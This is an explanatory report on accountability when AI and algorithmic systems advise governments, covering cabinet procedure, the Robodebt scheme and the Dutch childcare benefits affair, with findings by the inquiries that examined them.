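# Accountability when algorithmic systems advise executive government

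## What does accountability for advice to ministers mean?

In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they study policies and laws, estimate their effects and recommend what to do. An AI adviser is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that gives ministers or a cabinet analysis or recommendations, while ministers keep the legal power to decide. If a policy that began as AI advice later harms people, someone has to explain how it came about. It is not obvious whether that should be the minister who agreed to it, the officials who prompted the system, or the company that built the model.

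Governments worked out most of the accountability for human advisers' advice long ago, largely by convention rather than law. An AI adviser enters this existing arrangement, which already has weaknesses.

### Accountability and its neighbours

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the general use of the word, which Bovens likened to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and which politicians often use to sound trustworthy.

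The actor can be a single official or a whole department. The forum is the body the actor owes the account to, which can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, an inquiry, or an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies. Several forums can review the same decision, and they apply different tests. A court examines whether the decision was lawful, while an auditor may focus more on whether the money was well spent.

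The actor normally begins by telling the forum what it did and, if something failed, why. The forum then questions the actor and reaches a judgement, which may be favourable. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot issue binding orders. They expose the fault, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Bovens therefore prefers the term "consequences" to "sanctions". The definition still requires that consequences be possible, although some scholars would require only reporting and debate.

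The stricter version matters for software because an AI adviser can supply information on request and answer questions about its recommendation, but has no post or career to lose. On Bovens's definition, the actor has to be a person or organisation behind the system.

Responsibility is a looser idea than accountability. It can mean a duty, or just a sense of duty, without any forum to answer to. Many languages have one word for both ideas, but Dutch has *verantwoordelijkheid* for responsibility and *verantwoording* for giving an account, as Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*. *Ministerial accountability*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives a good example of responsibility. Estelle Morris resigned as education secretary in 2002, after problems with exam marking and other failures in the department. The prime minister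 had not asked her to resign, but she had come to doubt that she was up to the job.

Transparency means that people can see what happened. In Australia, cabinet records become open to the public after 20 years, under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* (2026), the official guide to cabinet business. But by then most of the ministers concerned will have left office, and nobody has to appear and explain what happened.

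Legal liability means that a person or body can face penalties or damages under a particular law. When Bovens wrote, Dutch prosecutors could bring criminal charges against local public bodies but not against the organs of the state. Ministers still answered to parliament for ministries that could not be prosecuted.

Control is different again. A minister who can switch an AI adviser off controls it, and nobody has thereby explained anything.

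### How advice reaches a cabinet

A cabinet is the group of senior ministers who take a government's main decisions. They usually make these decisions in response to a cabinet submission, a formal paper that asks the cabinet or one of its committees to decide. Procedures differ between countries, but Australia publishes its own in unusual detail. In its budget process, submissions contain New Policy Proposals, which describe individual measures and what they would cost.

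A minister first needs authority, normally from the prime minister, to bring the matter forward. Officials in the minister's department then draft the submission, but the minister takes full responsibility for it, even where officials did all the detailed work. Officials can circulate early drafts as often as they like. While drafting, they should consult the Treasury or the Department of Finance about money and the Australian Government Solicitor about law. Proposals that cost money must also comply with the Department of Finance's *Budget Process Operational Rules* (2023), which are standing rules endorsed by the cabinet.

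Under the timetable in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook*, the sponsoring department then releases an Exposure Draft at least ten business days before the meeting. Other departments use this draft to point out errors, impacts and risks. Their comments go back to the sponsoring minister and department, and the cabinet never sees them. Five business days before the meeting, a near-final version is circulated. The sponsoring department can no longer freely rewrite it, because a division of the prime minister's department now controls the text. Each consulted department may add up to half a page of formal comment to the final paper, and ministers and their staff do not clear these comments. Ministers receive the final paper three business days before they meet.

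The Australian government has changed how it handles legal advice on budget proposals since the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The inquiry examined a programme that used income averaging to claim welfare debts. The programme divided a person's yearly income equally over 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person earned in each. The inquiry recommended that any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal whenever it goes to other departments or cabinet ministers. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's follow-up inquiry into six people, reports that the prime minister's department told the commission in February 2026 that this change was in force.

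Few ministers can read every submission they receive, so they rely on a short summary brief. For Australian spending proposals, the Department of Finance writes the Green Brief, which summarises each proposal and its cost and gives the views of Finance and other central departments.

Then ministers meet in private. The prime minister steers the discussion towards a collective decision and has the final word if, exceptionally, none is possible. Notetakers are usually the only officials who attend the full cabinet. The minutes record what ministers decided, and the notebooks in which notetakers record the discussion stay closed for 30 years. Freedom of information law exempts cabinet documents altogether.

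The case for this secrecy is that ministers will argue honestly only if their disagreements stay confidential. As a result, an outside forum can see the decision but often not the advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme thought this harm outweighed the benefit and recommended repealing the exemption, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet still relies on it in its 2026 edition. An AI-written paper prepared for the cabinet would presumably count as a cabinet document like any other.

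### Who answers for the decision

In parliamentary systems of the British type, the minister is the first to be held accountable. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to parliament for the department's acts, including those the minister did not know of. Tim Durrant explains in a piece for the Institute for Government that this reasoning starts from a division of labour in which permanent officials advise and ministers make the final decisions. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to officials. Officials then account to ministers, ministers to representatives, and representatives to voters. Parliament can therefore start with the minister and does not have to work out which of several hundred officials did what.

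According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the convention of ministerial responsibility rests on the need for at least one elected person to answer to parliament for each government decision, whether or not that person was at fault. The Institute for Government explains that whether the minister then faces consequences depends on what went wrong, who knew about it and how the minister handles the aftermath.

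Ministers and officials have been held accountable unevenly. In the Crichel Down affair of 1954, British officials treated a landowner unfairly, and the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned although he had not known what they were doing. In 2020, after an uproar over school exam grades that a statistical model had helped to set, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top official left under government pressure. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed, and nobody had given parliament a clear account of what had happened.

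Parliament has only weak means of holding ministers to account. It can censure a minister, but the vote has no formal effect, and the prime minister decides whether the minister stays. It also cannot easily examine the advice a minister received. Under government guidance that parliament has never accepted, British officials appear before parliamentary committees as representatives of their ministers, and committees should not ask for their personal judgement of a policy.

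Ministers also bear collective responsibility. The Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility* defines this as the convention that individual members of the government answer for "the actions and decisions of government as a whole". An Australian cabinet decision binds every minister, including those who were absent or argued against it. A cabinet minister who cannot support it in public has to resign. Bovens doubts that it is fair to blame every member of a large organisation for what it did, since a clerk and a director are rarely equally at fault, but thinks the approach can work for a small body such as a cabinet.

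Presidential systems do without much of this. The United States Constitution gives executive power to one person, and the cabinet is a group of department heads who advise. The president may demand their opinions in writing and ignore them. They do not sit in Congress, which can question them in committee but can remove them only by impeachment, not by a vote of no confidence. Responsibility for a decision is usually clearer than in a cabinet system, and the president does not have to share it with colleagues. Bovens adds that where politicians fill the top posts with their own appointees, as in the United States, parties and their leading figures often serve as informal accountability forums.

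### Deciding, recommending and advising

Software can have three roles in government, which arguments about AI often confuse. It can decide cases, as when a program works out that someone owes money and the demand goes out without an official examining it. It can recommend a decision to an official, such as a caseworker who chooses whether to approve the proposed outcome of an application. Or it can advise on policy, such as whether a benefit should exist and on what terms. The first two roles lead to a decision about a named person, who can usually ask for a review. Policy advice goes into a minister's papers and may affect millions of people, but only after ministers, and often parliament, have acted on it.

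Policy advice can carry risks even when ministers are free to reject it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in 2015 Australia's Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that examines budget proposals, relied on Finance's summaries, called Green Briefs. The full proposals were attached, but members paid "usually scant regard to the attachments". They met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, while parliament was also sitting, and the workload left them little choice but to trust the summaries. The officials who wrote the summaries therefore chose the wording that voting members would read, although they had no vote themselves.

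Much of this evidence comes from Scott Morrison, then social services minister, who had an interest in showing how heavily ministers depend on their briefs. But no other witness contradicted it, and the Commission accepted it as the reality of modern government.

When an AI system only advises, the minister still signs the decision. How much the system influences that decision depends partly on whether the minister reads anything else and how much time there is before the meeting. A minister with time and a sceptical department can treat the system's recommendation as one opinion among several, but on a crowded day the same recommendation, shortened to two lines in a brief, may in effect be the decision.

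Language models add further difficulties. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Further training gets it to follow instructions, and developers connect it to search tools and databases so that it can carry out long tasks. No programmer wrote the rules by which it recommends one policy over another, so an auditor cannot simply look them up. It also usually writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

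A model's answer depends partly on things the minister may never see, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's question) and the wording of the question. The wording matters because models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or say what they seem to want. Anyone trying to reconstruct a piece of advice afterwards would need the advice record, which is the stored question, instructions, source documents, model version, output and human edits.

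Some people follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or stop looking for such evidence. This tendency is called automation bias. An aide shows it by skipping the legal annex because the AI summary mentions no legal problem. Others show selective adherence, following a system's advice only when it fits what they already believe.

Responsibility diffusion occurs when so many people and systems contribute to a decision that nobody can fairly hold any one of them to account for the whole. Bovens calls the human version the problem of many hands. With an AI adviser, the contributors also include the model's developer, the people who write its instructions, and the staff who edit its output.

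Contestability means that people affected by a decision, or those acting for them, can in practice challenge the decision and its basis and get it changed. For automated decisions, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called for a clear path to review and for independent experts to have access to the algorithms. But a person harmed by a policy may win an appeal in their own case while the advice behind the policy stays in a cabinet file for 20 years.

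## How did Robodebt get through Cabinet, and who answered for it?

The Robodebt proposal went through the Australian procedure of drafts, comments and summaries, but still reached ministers without the fact they most needed, which was that government lawyers had doubted it was legal. Officials, not an AI system, produced the advice. Two inquiries later questioned many of them and read their emails, so outsiders can trace in unusual detail how the advice passed between officials. The inquiries broadly agree on what happened to the paperwork, but disagree about whether the minister should have noticed the problem.

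### How averaging created debts

The Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. The Department of Human Services paid benefits, recovered overpayments and came up with Robodebt.

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight. For example, suppose someone earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, then spends 13 fortnights on benefit earning nothing, and reports all of this correctly. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the taper).

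The employer correctly tells the tax office that this person earned $20,800 in the year. Income averaging divides that by 26 and gets $800 a fortnight. The person declared no income while on benefit, so the $800 looks like undeclared income. The first $100 doesn't affect the benefit, but the other $700 reduces it by $350, so over 13 fortnights the system calculates an overpayment of $4,550. In fact the person owes nothing. Human Services also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, which it called a recovery fee. This would bring the bill to $5,005.

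The error in this example comes from dividing the income evenly. Every input is correct, so checking the tax data more carefully would not have found it. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same wage all year. It would also have worked here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the program often spread income over the period the employer stated. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year.

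Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, a mismatch used to be the start of an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

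Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch as evidence of a debt, and the recipient had to go online to disprove it. Some of the income was five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some recipients confirmed the employer's figure online because it was what they had earned that year, and the system then averaged it and raised a debt. Only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so officials could expect averaging to settle most cases.

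### From the legal warning to the committee's approval

Human Services first raised the idea with Social Services in late 2014. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings, so averaging might not comply. Policy advice at the time was that a debt calculated this way might also be wrong.

Scott Morrison became social services minister that December. In January 2015 he told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials in both departments knew that he wanted savings. On 12 February Human Services sent an Executive Minute to him and the human services minister, Marise Payne, asking for authority to develop several proposals. Officials noted in the minute that Social Services thought the scheme might need a change of policy and would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February,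 agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary legislation.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a week later, on 27 February, Mark Withnell, the general manager for business integrity at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. To support this claim, he deleted the references to averaging from the New Policy Proposal and added that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. By 3 March the draft no longer mentioned legal risk and stated that no legislation was necessary.

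Officials had estimated in the minute that the scheme would bring in $1.2 billion, and in the new proposal they still expected $1.1 billion from the same 866,857 reviews. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the averaging had been dropped. Openly changing the law would also have been awkward, because it would have meant rewriting, years later, the terms on which people had received their benefits. The commission expected that parliament and the public would have resisted.

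The Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, 33 days after Morrison signed the minute. The package containing it was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone.

By then, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the two officials whom Withnell had misled knew that the scheme used averaging. They had accepted the Human Services view that it was the same in principle as the averaging compliance officers had long used as a last resort, and so needed no new law. Under the scheme, however, nobody would first look for better information, as those officers had. The two officials were therefore no longer deceived when ministers met, but the proposal still contained the wording that the deception had produced, and nobody had restored the warning.

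### How the scheme survived until 2019

Human Services fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By the end of the year, people were publicly complaining about false debts and questioning whether averaging was lawful. Alan Tudge, by then the human services minister, warned on television that people who owed money might go to prison. In January 2017 the department paused the system to fix some of its problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation.

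The Ombudsman's staff met two senior officials from Social Services, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, on 16 January. The Royal Commission, as quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that neither official mentioned the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, the department sent a single document containing the 2014 advice and new, more favourable advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. The department also said that the 2014 lawyers had been considering a different proposal. This was false, but the department withheld the instructions to those lawyers, which would have shown that.

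In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law and with policy, and Human Services then restarted it. The scheme had yet to reach most of the people it would affect. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists, in a footnote, 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the programme.

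Human Services had meanwhile hired the consultancy PwC to examine what was going wrong. PwC had largely finished its final report by the middle of 2017 when someone told the firm not to deliver it. The department paid the rest of the fee anyway. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, had given the instruction. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of that instruction and found none in the eight documents it received. It concluded that Malisa Golightly, a deputy head who managed the contract, had more likely made the decision without Campbell's involvement.

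The department apparently worried that PwC's report, if kept in its own files, might leak or be obtained under freedom of information law. It did not mind the slide presentation PwC had also prepared for the minister, which was about as damning, because that was a confidential cabinet paper and would probably never become public. In this instance, officials told the minister the facts but kept them from everyone else.

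Doubts about legality resurfaced in 2018, when Renee Leon, the new head of Human Services, raised them with the department's chief lawyer. They were not settled until September 2019, nearly five years after the first advice, when the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) pointed out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that numerous tribunal rulings had rejected averaging in the meantime. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it decided to cancel the existing ones. Accounts that date the end of Robodebt to 2020 usually refer to the later decision.

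### How many people, and how much money?

Published figures for Robodebt differ by hundreds of thousands of people and more than a billion dollars, mainly because they measure different things. According to Beach, whose figures are the most useful, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Larger counts of people include some who never had a debt based on averaging. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) put the class action at 648,000 members. This included people who received a letter and supplied their real income, and whose debt the department then calculated in the ordinary way. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims" but gives no basis for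 the number. The 866,857 in the original proposal were planned reviews. The three versions of the programme carried out about 1.15 million reviews, and one person could face several.

The table breaks down the money using the amounts in the 2026 judgment. The uncollected sum is the amount the government claimed minus the amount it collected.

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money collected from people, which the government later refunded | about $751 million |
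| Debts claimed but never collected, which the government later cancelled | about $1,012 million |
| Compensation under the 2021 settlement | about $112 million |
| Compensation under the 2026 settlement | up to $475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the 2026 settlement | up to $73.5 million |
| Total | about $2,424 million |

This total probably explains why The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* mentions an earlier "payout" of more than $1.8 billion, which is close to the sum of the first three rows. But about $1 billion of that was cancelled false debts, not money paid to anyone. The $1.2 billion in the 2021 headline must also include some cancelled debts, since refunds and compensation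 at that point came to only about $863 million.

Excluding refunds and cancellations, the two settlements cost the government up to $660 million, on top of what it spent running and investigating the scheme. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The second settlement happened because the Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen in 2021. The documents allowed them to allege misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or did not care whether they were, and knew that people would probably suffer as a result. The government settled before a trial.

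About 125,000 people registered for a share of the $475 million. A litigation funder takes $35 million of it, which leaves an average of about $3,500 each. Someone who had repaid a debt based wholly on averaging, like the person in the example, can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment and perhaps receive much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, lists expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments. Individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the cabinet committee's decision.

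### Should the minister have asked?

Both commissions accept that the proposal was misleading. The Royal Commission held that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled". It reasoned that the *Cabinet Handbook* of the time made ministers fully responsible for their submissions, and that Morrison understood the scheme still used averaging. He had also signed a departmental minute warning that the scheme needed new legislation. Five weeks later he sponsored a proposal in which the same department said, without giving a reason, that it did not. The Royal Commission concluded that he should have asked why the legal position had changed, and that he "chose not to inquire". Beach reproduces the main passage of this reasoning.

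Morrison called the findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", as The New Daily (2023) reported.

Three years later the National Anti-Corruption Commission largely sided with Morrison. It first argued that a minute like the one from February only authorised early work, at a stage when departments often disagreed and ministers left them to settle their differences later. A New Policy Proposal was the finished product. The heads of the departments had signed off on it, and ministers treated their signatures as a guarantee that officials had dealt with all the issues. The Commission reasoned that Morrison was not a lawyer and could not be expected to work out for himself why a legal problem had gone away.

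The proposal had also passed through other departments, and none objected. The commission reasoned that the Department of Finance, in particular, must have understood that the savings depended on averaging. The committee had 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio before it and worked from Finance's Green Briefs. The commission thought that any minister working at that pace would have relied on the summary. It added that an experienced politician who suspected a deception would have expected it to come out and would have been unlikely to keep quiet.

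The two commissions also differed on what Morrison would have been told if he had asked the question he never asked. In the Royal Commission's version, Wilson would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging. Morrison would have known this was wrong, and the deception would have collapsed. In the other commission's version, the head of Social Services would have consulted Wilson, who would have consulted one of the officials Human Services had by then persuaded. Morrison would have been told that the department now understood the scheme better and saw no legal problem, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

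Neither version can be proved, and the second depends on several people behaving as the commission presumes they would. But the second is more worrying for anyone designing safeguards because, if it is right, a diligent minister would have asked the obvious question and received a confident wrong answer from the people best placed to know.

The workload argument is weaker for Morrison than for his colleagues. The other ministers on the committee had only a summary and a misleading proposal, while Morrison had read and signed the earlier warning and could have compared the proposal with it. As the sponsoring minister, he had reason to look for a contradiction between the two, especially when the scheme would affect hundreds of thousands of people, though it is understandable that he missed it among 51 proposals.

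The two commissions disagree partly because they had different jobs. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had met his responsibility to the cabinet, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission asked whether he had been dishonest or acted in bad faith. Their conclusions on those questions are compatible, since a minister can fail in that responsibility while acting honestly and in good faith. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission also said it had difficulty seeing why Morrison should be regarded as at fault at all, which contradicts the Royal Commission's report.

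The two inquiries also had different evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme relied heavily on emails and briefs because so little direct evidence of events was available. The later inquiry re-examined that material and heard 39 witnesses in private, including all six people under investigation. Morrison had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice, and the Royal Commission rejected this as untrue. With this additional evidence, the later inquiry found that compliance officers had used averaging as a last resort, but it did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison so.

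### Who faced consequences

The Royal Commission put its findings about six people in a sealed chapter and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

| Person | Post at the time | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Knew of averaging and the legal problem, and did nothing to see that the cabinet knew | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
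| Serena Wilson | Deputy head, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Took part in misleading the cabinet committee and hid the legal problem from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
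| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed the cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to act on any of the referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. An independent reviewer then recommended an investigation, and this second inquiry began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour.

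Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the most important admissions came out during the investigation, and a criminal court could not use them. Both officials had already retired from the public service. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended changing the law so that former public servants could still face a disciplinary finding.

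Kilgour agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments ran the scheme, but pointed out that serious maladministration is often not corruption. That is a fair reading of the law, and it means that most of what went wrong fell outside the only process that could find an individual's conduct corrupt.

Several other ministers who were not among the six received harsh criticism. The Royal Commission called Tudge's use of welfare recipients' information in the media an abuse of power. It found that a later minister, Christian Porter, should at least have asked his department for its legal advice. Another, Stuart Robert, had defended the scheme with statistics that "he knew could not be right", according to a passage Shorten read out in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Morrison had become prime minister by the time the scheme ended.

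Three months after the corruption findings, Beach called Robodebt "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility" in a Federal Court judgment approving a settlement. No minister or official had been on trial. The misfeasance claim concerned the conduct of five officials and no ministers. Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth liable for what those officials did, so the public pays the compensation.

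In Bovens's terms, the accounts and the judgements were eventually plentiful. Consequences for individuals were mostly reputational, and they came years after the decisions.

### What a budget proposal must now contain

The National Anti-Corruption Commission named four main causes of Withnell's conduct. The branch that designed the scheme was profoundly ignorant of social security law. Its staff did not properly involve the department's own lawyers. The timetable was rushed and unrealistic. Golightly unreasonably pressured staff to deliver on time and within the early cost estimates, even though staff had raised concerns that called for independent legal advice.

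The Royal Commission traced the pressure further up, to Morrison's public talk of a crackdown and his search for savings. Kilgour found no evidence that Morrison had asked anyone to avoid legislation, and every official who testified on the point said he had not asked them to. These accounts can both be true, because officials can work out what a minister would like to hear without being told.

Kilgour's remedy is for a competent, independent legal adviser to confirm in writing that a measure of this kind complies with the law before it goes to the committee. Ministers should receive that opinion with the proposal. If someone had sought such advice in 2015, the commission thought it very likely that ministers would have either rejected Robodebt or approved it only with a change in the law. But Kilgour made no formal recommendation, because the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget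 process already seemed to cover the problem.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every New Policy Proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, as distinct from legislation to authorise the spending (Recommendation 15.1). Any legal advice on that point should accompany the proposal (15.2). The proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it (15.3), and the standard checklist should make clear who advised on which legal risk (15.4). For measures to recover overpayments, the departments should document the assumptions behind their estimates (15.5) and give that material to Finance so that it can test the assumptions (15.6).

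Only some of this would have helped in 2015. The proposal already stated, wrongly, that no legislation was necessary. Recommendation 15.2 is the strongest because it could have put the 2014 advice in front of the committee, but the government accepted it only in principle. In its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet response, it argued that "clear, concise and succinct summaries of legal issues" would help ministers more than full copies of the advice. So although the department now counts 15.1 to 15.5 as implemented, ministers do not necessarily receive the advice itself.

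Summaries make practical sense, since ministers who ignore attachments will probably ignore a legal opinion too. But a summary depends on the honesty and understanding of whoever writes it, which was the weak point in 2015. The recommendations also fall short of what Kilgour described. They cover how to handle existing legal advice, but none of the six requires a department to get an independent opinion, so a branch that never consults a lawyer would have nothing to attach.

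Attaching the advice may not be enough either. In 2017 the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice but not the instructions the lawyers had worked from, and so could not tell that the advice was about the same scheme.

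## What did inquiries into other automated welfare systems find?

Software had a narrower role in the Dutch childcare benefits affair than in Robodebt, where the automated calculation was itself the mistake. A risk-scoring model that used applicants' nationality helped Dutch officials decide whose papers to check. The debts that ruined families came from a recovery rule that the tax service had chosen and the courts had upheld, and officials could have applied that rule without software. Two parliamentary inquiries examined the affair, but the first had no mandate to investigate the use of nationality.

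### How a small error became a large debt

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax service's benefits department pays the allowance and recovers overpayments, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions. About 583,000 households were receiving the allowance when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the department.

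Before the system started, the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax service depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (*Ongekend onrecht*, 2020), the cabinet argued in effect that the service had to work like a machine because it would pay so many benefits. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it. *Unprecedented injustice* came out of the first inquiry and is the main source for what ministers and officials knew.

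The law did not specify what should happen if a parent had paid only part of the personal contribution. In 2009 the tax service asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the whole allowance at zero in such cases. The lawyer replied that it could set a lower amount and should judge each case on its merits, but that the strict reading, under which the parent would get nothing, was "arguable". The service chose the strict reading and later extended it to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

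Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and the parent paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. Together, the parent and the state paid 98 per cent of the bill, so a proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by 2 per cent and recover €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay all €9,000, even though the money had already been spent on childcare. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances and so faced the largest debts.

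The Council of State also has a judicial division, the highest court for these disputes, which helped to keep the rule in place. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary (a junior minister) for finance, wanted to ask one group of parents only for the contributions they had not paid. Then, on 19 December, the court let full recovery stand. Officials told Weekers that the law left no other option, and he accepted this. The tax service had gone to court for permission to recover the full amount, but it now treated the ruling as requiring it to do so.

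Parents who could not pay could ask for a repayment plan based on their income. If the service thought they had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused and demanded the full debt in 24 equal instalments, which would be €375 a month in the example. It could also seize a car or force the sale of a home. Between 2012 and 2019 it labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and a later random check suggested that 94 per cent of these labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. In a memo from February 2016, officials proposed applying the label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The committee could not establish what became of the proposal.

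### The fraud drive

In 2013 Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used false addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians had already promised to be tougher on fraud, and they now demanded tougher measures still. Weekers announced extra checks before payment and warned parliament that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. The cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister, Mark Rutte. The tax service got €25 million for additional checks but had to recoup that sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits, which gave it a financial reason to find mistakes.

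A new team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, looked for childcare organisations and intermediaries that arranged fraud. Where the tax service suspected fraud, it stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents before investigating any parent individually. Senior officials talked of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach but had no figures to support that ratio. In 2015 they noted that they should discuss the fate of the 20% with politicians. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared.

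The best-known of these investigations, CAF 11, found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the service still treated parents with children there as suspected fraudsters.

### What the model did

The risk model scored childcare allowance applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials then checked the applications it selected and could ask for more documents. They had to do this without knowing why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

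Amnesty also described a discriminatory loop. If officials check foreign nationals more often, they will find more of their mistakes, and a model that learns from those results may then score foreign nationals even higher. The data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was improper and discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

The tax service used nationality outside the model too. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that it admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals. It should have deleted its data on Dutch people's second nationality in January 2014, because a second nationality has no bearing on the right to childcare allowance. The regulator fined the finance minister, as head of the tax service, €2.75 million for these practices, according to Computable. A separate fine of €3.7 million, also imposed by one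 part of the state on another, followed over a list of fraud signals that held data on at least 244,273 people.

Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but a Dutch parent with a missing signature would still have owed a year's allowance. A proportionate recovery rule would have made most debts far smaller, but foreign nationals would still have faced more checks. The CAF investigations started from a childcare organisation and reached parents through it, so they could harm people regardless of the model's score.

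The model made some families much more likely to come to officials' attention, but it was officials who made the accusations and stopped the payments. Saying that an algorithm falsely accused thousands of parents therefore puts too much of the blame on the software.

### Sandra Palmen's memo

Sandra Palmen was the benefits department's technical coordinator, responsible for making sure it followed the law. In December 2016 her manager asked her to look at the CAF 11 case. On 7 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the tax service had broken the law when it stopped the allowances in that case. Within days Palmen wrote a memo to the management team, concluding that the service had acted culpably and advising it to change course completely and offer the parents compensation in a settlement.

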